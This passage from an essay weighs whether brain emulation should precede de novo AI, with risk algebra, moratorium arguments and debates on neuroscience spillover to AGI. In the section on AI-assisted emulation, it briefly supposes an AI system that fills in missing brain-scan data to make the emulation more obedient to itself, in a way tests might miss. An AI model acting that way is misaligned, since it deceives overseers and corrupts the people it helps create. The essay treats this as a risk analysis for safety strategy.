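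In the LessWrong thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, one commenter argued that emulation would speed up careless AI research as much as safety research unless safety researchers controlled most of the emulations, which seemed unlikely. Another replied that making AI safe is much harder than making it powerful, so today's safety researchers would need far more people and computers than their competitors to finish first. In a race for emulation, the reply continued, a narrow win might be enough, because the winner, whoever it was, would have no strong reason to rush to build AGI. The first commenter answered that the winner might still rush out of "natural stupidity".

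A group that narrowly won the race to emulation might build AGI quickly, probably to stay ahead of a rival it expected to have emulations soon rather than out of stupidity. Salamon's argument therefore works best when one careful group has a long, secure lead. Such a lead would also make that group powerful enough to rule everyone else.

Eth considers what would happen without such a group, in the competitive economy Hanson describes. Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. Hanson has weaker evidence that they would also be more law-abiding, better coordinated and better prepared for disasters. These traits would all help with AI safety, but Eth concedes that firms under competitive pressure might treat safeguards as dispensable. He also hopes that people will choose unusually ethical candidates to upload, but admits that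 a market would favor profitable ones.

### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

Bostrom objects that developing emulations first would add a danger without removing the one from AI. As Eth summarises it, de novo AI would eventually be more powerful than emulations because it doesn't have to work like a brain, so people would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI. If AI came first and went well, it could presumably help to introduce emulations safely, leaving only one great danger to survive.

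Some simple algebra, which is not Bostrom's, makes the choice clearer. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if de novo AI comes first. Let *e* be the chance that the arrival of emulations causes one, and *b* the chance that AI causes one later if people survive the emulations. Emulation first is safer only if

*e* + (1 − *e*)*b* < *a*

or, rearranged, if *b* is less than (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). For example, if *a* is 30% and *e* is 10%, *b* has to be below about 22%. Emulations would need to cut the later risk from AI by about a quarter just to make up for the risk they brought. The table gives the highest value of *b* at which emulation first breaks even.

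| Risk if AI comes first (*a*) | Emulation risk (*e*) of 5% | Emulation risk of 10% | Emulation risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | never safer | never safer |
| 30% | 26% | 22% | 12.5% |
| 86% | 85% | 84% | 82.5% |

The last row comes from a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit. Its report, quoted in the LessWrong thread, gave "a roughly 14% chance of win" if de novo AI came first, and the table counts the other 86% or so as catastrophe. Someone that pessimistic should welcome emulations even if they would reduce the later risk only slightly, while someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should welcome them only if they would be very safe and very helpful. The formula can't settle the dispute because all these probabilities are guesses, but it shows why people who agree about emulations may disagree about whether they should come first.

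Eth accepts that there would be two transitions, but he thinks the later one would be much more dangerous, so who handles it matters most. He argues that if a team of brilliant and ethical emulations couldn't build safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to. That is probably true of one team working without rivals. It doesn't follow that *b* is lower than *a*, because emulations working for other people might build unsafe AI before the good team finished.

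The formula treats every catastrophe as equally bad, which favours emulations. 80,000 Hours warns that digital people, its term for uploaded minds, would not age or die, so their values could become entrenched for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian government. If such a tyranny would be worse than extinction, *e* should be given more weight. The formula also leaves out the suffering of emulations in failed versions and tests. One omission counts against emulations instead, because well-run emulations might reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war, before AI arrived.

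80,000 Hours concludes that work on emulation could be extremely valuable to someone who is pessimistic about other AI, provided it makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. It is reasonably confident that research on governing emulations could be important, but not that speeding up the technology would be good overall. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mainly objects to what researchers would discover while developing emulation. Even so, it accepts that the large risks of a finished emulation would probably be worth taking, given the danger from AGI.

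Some people would prefer a moratorium on AGI to either technology. They think emulations would be safer than AGI made by machine learning, but not safe enough, because even kind people make mistakes, and a superhuman mind that acted for a very long subjective time might make a fatal one. If a group of emulations had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophic accident each subjective year, the risk over Salamon's 4,000 years would be about 33%. At 1 in 100,000, it would be about 4%.

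The usual reply is that minds so far beyond ours should also be better at avoiding accidents. Their risk per subjective year would also be much lower if they worked on mathematics instead of experiments that could go wrong. But emulations restricted to mathematics could do little to stop somebody else from building dangerous AI. A moratorium would therefore be safer, while it lasted, than relying on emulations, and it would give people time to find out whether emulations could be trusted. Some supporters of emulation also favour a moratorium.

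### Which is likely to come first

AI researchers were divided over emulation by 2014. The reading group's notes describe a survey by Müller and Bostrom that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let people choose more than one. Whole-brain emulation was chosen by 46% of participants at AGI conferences, but by nobody in a group drawn from the 100 most cited authors in AI.

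So far the most cited authors look right. AI systems already do some of the skilled work that Hanson expected emulations to do, and the agents behind the 2026 break-ins did work that would otherwise require a skilled human intruder. Researchers have not yet emulated a whole worm.

According to 80,000 Hours, one advantage of emulation is that success with simple animals would give society some warning before human emulations arrived. That warning hasn't come yet, which is evidence that human emulation isn't close. De novo AI has no equivalent sequence of animals to watch, and it can acquire a dangerous ability before its developers have thought to test for it.

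Extra money alone probably cannot close the gap between emulation and AGI. If human emulation is 40 years away at the present pace and AGI is ten years away, emulation researchers would have to work four times as fast for the two to arrive at the same time. Forty years is near the optimistic end of Baum's range. Emulation would have a better chance of arriving first if AGI took much longer than ten years, but the events of 2026 give little reason to count on that.

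The present lead of de novo AI also makes the comparison less fair than it looks, because people can already see the faults of existing AI systems, while the emulations in these arguments are imaginary and usually work as intended. The first real emulations would have faults too, including some that no one has thought of.

Whole-brain emulation might still arrive before AGI if governments banned the most advanced AI research for decades. The same data centres could run emulations or train AI, so inspectors would have to check what the computers were doing as well as count them. The ban would also have to cover AI research by emulations, or emulations would build AGI in place of human researchers.

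Salamon mentions another route, in which a partly controlled AI system helps to create emulations, which then help to build more advanced AI. This is more plausible now than when she proposed it, because AI already helps to trace neurons in brain scans. But people would have to trust the AI system before they had any emulations to check its work. If the system filled in parts of a brain that the scan had missed, it could make the emulation slightly more obedient to it than the original person would have been, and tests might not reveal the change. The most dangerous part of the transition to AI might also be over before the first emulation was ready.

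Without a long pause or help from AI, an attempt to get emulations first would be very unlikely to succeed. If *a* is 30%, *e* is 10% and *b* is 15%, getting emulations first would reduce the total risk from 30% to 23.5%. A programme with a 1% chance of achieving this would reduce the expected risk by 0.065 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,500. That could still justify a great deal of spending if the alternative is human extinction. But an increase in the risk from AI only slightly larger than this reduction would cancel the benefit, and brain research might cause one by giving AI developers new ideas.

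## Whether brain emulation research should be sped up or slowed

Brain research could help AI developers because scientists will learn to copy useful parts of a brain long before they can copy a whole one. A partial brain emulation is a working model of some of a brain's parts or functions. Even an accurate simulation of how a single human neuron changes over several weeks would count. A project meant to create trustworthy human minds might therefore speed up the development of AI that is nothing like a human.

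### Why partial success might do harm

One critic considers emulation research net harmful by default. The critic accepts that a complete emulation would probably be worth its risks, because it might stop AI from killing everyone. But the critic thinks solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be bad, because AI developers could use the partial results long before anyone could turn them into a complete emulation.

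Those percentages are predictions, not measurements, and they reflect an expectation that some pieces will arrive much earlier than others. Mouse brains are easier to study than human ones, and electrical signals that last milliseconds are easier to study than changes in gene activity that last for days. An AI developer also needs fewer pieces than someone emulating a whole brain. Someone who knew how the cortex learns could train an artificial version on any data, without copying anybody's memories or conscience.

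How much this matters depends on the size of the spillover. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that getting emulations before AGI would cut the risk of catastrophe by 6.5 percentage points. If the research raised the risk from AI by half a point whether or not it succeeded, it would need almost an 8% chance of producing emulations before AGI to break even. If it raised the risk by a hundredth of a point, a chance of about 0.15% would be enough.

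According to a comment on *Digital people could make AI safer*, the neuroscience behind brain emulation might also be useful long before anyone emulates a whole brain, for example by enabling fast connections between brains and computers, which might help with AI alignment.

Another commenter told the critic that a sensible project would start with mice, and that an emulated mouse would never become dangerous however long it ran. The critic answered that someone else could take the emulated mouse's cortex, enlarge it many times and train it. The commenter also thought AI companies were advancing quickly enough without such help. The critic replied that people who expect emulations to save the world from AI must think emulations would have abilities that AI lacks. If so, the research would at some point put those abilities into a computer, where AI developers could copy them. This is a good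 reply to anyone who values emulations for their intelligence. It is weaker against people who would trust emulations more than AI, since a government might prefer emulated guards to equally capable AI for that reason.

The critic doubts that a single secret project could keep its discoveries to itself for the many years it would need to copy a whole person, even if it published nothing until then. Staff would leave for other jobs, and outsiders can learn a lot just from hearing that something works. Copying brains without studying them wouldn't avoid the problem, because a machine that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex.

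Leaving learning out of the emulation would avoid the most dangerous discoveries, but the critic thinks the emulation would then be only about as useful as existing language models.

### What a map of the brain would reveal

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, mostly agrees with the critic but argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that mapping the brain's connections is an exception. He thinks that some parts of the brain, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem do other work, including producing the reward signals and social instincts that shape what people learn to want.

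Byrnes hopes scientists will understand the hypothalamus and brainstem well before they understand the cortex. If the cortex comes first, developers could build powerful brain-like AI and want it to feel compassion, but not know how to make it do so. Neuroscience is currently heading that way, because the researchers with the best grasp of algorithms mostly study the cortex, which he also thinks is easier to understand.

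A connectome could help to correct this, but Byrnes expects further maps of the cortex to add little. A map of an adult's cortex shows the connections that a lifetime of learning has produced, much as a model's weights show the results of training, and it gives only indirect evidence of the learning method. Neuroscientists have also already published an enormous number of papers on the cortex.

The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits with specialised jobs. Researchers have neglected most of them, except those relevant to well-studied diseases, such as the hunger circuits involved in obesity. In his later exchange with the critic, he estimated that these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that scientists carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, describing 2,000 groups would take two centuries. A connectome would help researchers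 decide which groups to study first, though it wouldn't identify the circuit for compassion.

Marblestone and Payne make a similar case for public funding in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They also think that training language models on people's ratings shapes the models' behaviour but seems not to change their internal drives. Byrnes contributed to the essay, so it isn't independent support.

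Byrnes's distinction between what a brain has learned and how it learns is sound, but a detailed map could still help AI developers rule out learning methods that couldn't have produced the wiring. Copying human social circuits may also not make a machine kind, because in people those circuits work alongside circuits for anger and status, in a body, and through a long childhood. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely to reveal much about human values that researchers couldn't learn more cheaply from people and language models. Byrnes could answer that he wants to know what makes people care about one another, not what they value.

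The map might also arrive after AGI, too late to help anyone build the first one safely. In 2023 Byrnes thought it "not crazy" to hope for a whole primate connectome in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer working on connectomics replied that even a mouse connectome in roughly a decade would be somewhat optimistic. Byrnes has since spoken of a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 or later. The later dates are more believable, because the largest synapse-level map of mammalian brain tissue still covers one cubic millimetre.

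### Delaying AI or solving alignment

Byrnes and the critic both think that a project to create human emulations would probably do more harm than good, although Byrnes holds this view weakly. Both would like the cortex's learning method to stay unknown for as long as possible. The critic also partly accepts that mapping might be an exception. They disagree mainly about how to use the time before AGI arrives.

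The critic's priority is to delay AGI, which treaties, professional norms and social stigma could postpone for a long time. The critic thinks alignment is probably too hard for present-day researchers to solve, though people with enhanced intelligence might do better. The critic also considers it fortunate that nobody knows how the brain learns, because research that revealed this would weaken any pause. As a rough illustration, the critic wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause by two years to gain an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years.

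Byrnes also wants delay, but he doesn't believe it can last forever, because that would mean stopping AI-related basic research everywhere on Earth. Someone will eventually have to solve alignment, and some of the work takes decades no matter how many people work on it. He therefore wants slow projects such as a human connectome to start now, and would accept a very small acceleration of AI in return for a large gain in safety.

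The critic distrusts that bargain because AI safety researchers have made it before, with bad results, and their funders couldn't tell which projects would do harm. Some projects may be good, the critic argues, but funders who can't identify them should put their money elsewhere. Byrnes agrees that this history justifies suspicion but thinks funders still have to examine each argument. He distinguishes research on what goals an AI system should have from research on how it achieves them. Developers need the second kind to build AGI but hardly need the first.

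TsviBT, a contributor to LessWrong, suspects that research safe enough to publish will miss the hardest part of the problem. TsviBT argues that any highly capable mind has a source of new knowledge, and that this source involves deep change. An AI system that began with something like compassion might reinterpret or lose it as it learned. Byrnes answers that we accept the same uncertainty about future generations, whose decisions we can't predict either. TsviBT replies that we can expect our descendants to share our values because they will be human, a reason that doesn't apply to a machine.

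This reply shows that borrowed social circuits would give less assurance than a faithful copy of a person. They could still be useful, because developers who have to align a brain-like AI system would be better off knowing how human kindness works. Byrnes is therefore more persuasive about mapping the deep brain, unless a decades-long pause becomes likely, but the critic is more persuasive about research on how the cortex learns, since even Byrnes wants that research to come later.

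### Copying a brain without understanding it

The critic assumes that researchers must understand much of the brain before they can emulate it, but Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who founded Carboncopies, has described a more direct route. Researchers would identify which of the brain's operations matter, and at what level of detail, and reproduce them on other hardware (Koene 2011). They would then have access to every operation and could learn by experiment how to modify the mind's abilities.

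*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Koene himself raised the worry that emulation research might supply the missing insight for superintelligent AI. He and Anders Sandberg concluded that it wouldn't necessarily, because researchers might reproduce what neurons do at a low level without learning how networks of them produce intelligence. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, told the same workshop that emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineered AI should work better, which suggests that AI developers might have little use for the results of emulation research. Wiley sits on the Carboncopies board, so the account comes from people who want emulation to succeed.

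Byrnes thinks emulation without understanding is impractical. He says even the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it had to simulate every transistor in a chip. Simple models of neurons need far less computing than this suggests, but they leave out most of the biology, and someone has to know which omissions are harmless. The evidence so far supports Byrnes, since biologists have had the worm's complete wiring for forty years and still can't emulate it. Koene and Sandberg may be right that scanning alone teaches AI developers little, but a working emulation needs much more than a scan.

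Another reason brain-like AI would probably come before emulation is that its developers don't need to understand all of the brain's methods. They can fill the gaps with ordinary software, whereas the same substitutions in an emulation might change the person.

Eth compares de novo AI, neuromorphic AI and emulation, and recommends a different policy. He ranks neuromorphic AI as the least safe of the three, so he favours technology that would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. He proposes nanoscale probes that would sit inside a living brain and record every neuron in a large circuit, along with many chemical signals. He thinks much of the brain's processing happens at this scale, so emulation is unlikely without such probes.

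Nobody has built these probes, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever record a whole human brain cell by cell. If the probes worked, they could record neurons changing as an animal learned. Those recordings would be excellent evidence about how the cortex learns, and neuromorphic AI researchers could use them immediately, while emulation would still need a complete scan and a model of everything else. Eth's proposal would therefore improve safety only if emulation followed the probes very quickly.

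### Whether AI's progress has changed the worry

In his Scientific American essay, Baum saw a case for holding off on neuroscience and imaging research until people better understand whether uploading is a good idea. But he noted that neuroscience advances medicine and AI, and that imaging helps with pollution monitoring and landmine detection. He thought these benefits probably outweighed the risks in the near term, though some lines of research might eventually need restricting. Baum counted progress in AI as a benefit of neuroscience, while the critic considers it the main harm.

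The worry has become less urgent in one respect since then, because developers have built today's AI systems with little help from brain research. The critic accepts this and explains that neuroscience hasn't yet produced much worth using. If AGI arrives within ten years by present methods, discoveries that take neuroscientists thirty years can't hasten it.

The clearest spillover from brain mapping to AI so far is fairly harmless. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes TensorStore, software that the company's brain-mapping team developed to store enormous data sets. Machine-learning researchers now use it widely. TensorStore saves AI developers some work but contains nothing about how brains think.

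However, investors now fund the kind of research that the critic fears. The startup Flourish reportedly raised $500 million in a round backed by Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). The company says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it hopes an in-house neuroscience laboratory will help it build far more efficient models. *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars* adds that it also wants to solve continual learning, in which a system keeps learning as it works, and to discover the fundamental algorithm of thought. Flourish would therefore have the money and motive to use a helpful finding about the cortex. But the critic acknowledges that if Flourish made the discovery by itself, emulation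 researchers would have little left to reveal.

The answer also depends heavily on whether present AI methods stall. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, Byrnes discusses why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI. In 2023 he expected language models to level off before they could radically transform the world. They have improved a great deal since, which is evidence against his prediction so far. If they do level off, a discovery about how brains learn could restart progress.

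The worry has therefore weakened for the next few years, but it would become serious, and the research most dangerous, under a long international ban on advanced AI. Inspectors could find large data centres, but they might miss a learning method borrowed from the brain if it needed very little power. Emulation research would also be most useful under such a ban, when emulations would have their best chance of arriving before advanced AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes a very simple estimate that investing $100 million before AGI would reduce risk at a rate of about three chances in 100,000 per billion dollars. Most of that small benefit comes from scenarios with a global moratorium.

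### What to fund and what to restrict

A general slowdown would treat very different kinds of research alike. The ratings in this table's last column are judgements, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Research | Medical benefit | Contribution to emulation | Possible contribution to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning and mapping | Finding circuits involved in disease | Essential | Small for wiring alone |
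| Neuron modelling | Understanding neurological illness and testing treatments | Essential, and furthest from success | Large if it explains how the cortex learns |
| Brain preservation | A speculative chance of later revival | Keeps tissue intact for scanning | Very small |
| Governance research | None directly | Makes emulation safer, not sooner | Very small |

Scanning deserves support because slowing it would harm patients considerably without withholding much from AI developers. Funders could start with the hypothalamus and brainstem, which would provide most of what Byrnes wants for much less money than mapping the whole brain. This wouldn't remove the risk, since the same microscopes and software would later work on the cortex.

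Neuron modelling is harder to judge. *Consciousness and the Self*, a university ethics essay, says that researchers pursue brain emulation primarily to treat or cure neurological conditions. A model of a damaged circuit could serve that purpose without explaining how a healthy cortex learns, but a model of how memories form might help both dementia patients and AI companies. A ban would obstruct medicine and be hard to enforce across thousands of ordinary laboratories. Public funders could instead pay for models of particular diseases and decline projects that mainly aim to build an artificial cortex that learns. A fixed rule like this would also suit funders if, as the critic fears, they can't judge how dangerous each project is.

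Brain preservation could reduce the pressure to hurry. Someone dying now has a strong reason to want emulation soon, but a preserved brain could wait until people knew whether emulation was safe. Nobody has revived a preserved person, so clinics shouldn't sell preservation as a treatment. Donors should say in advance what kinds of emulation they would accept, because they couldn't refuse later.

Governance research, which 80,000 Hours favours, has the fewest drawbacks. It costs little compared with thousands of electron microscopes, and work on copying limits or the treatment of test subjects could also apply to other digital minds.

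None of this supports a race to build human emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg's case for haste is weaker now that computing is the smallest obstacle. Governments could decide now what would justify restrictions later, such as a model of mouse cortex that learns unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as a living mouse. Once such a model exists, governments could require its developers to protect it as they would an advanced AI system and to have outsiders review the learning method before publishing it.
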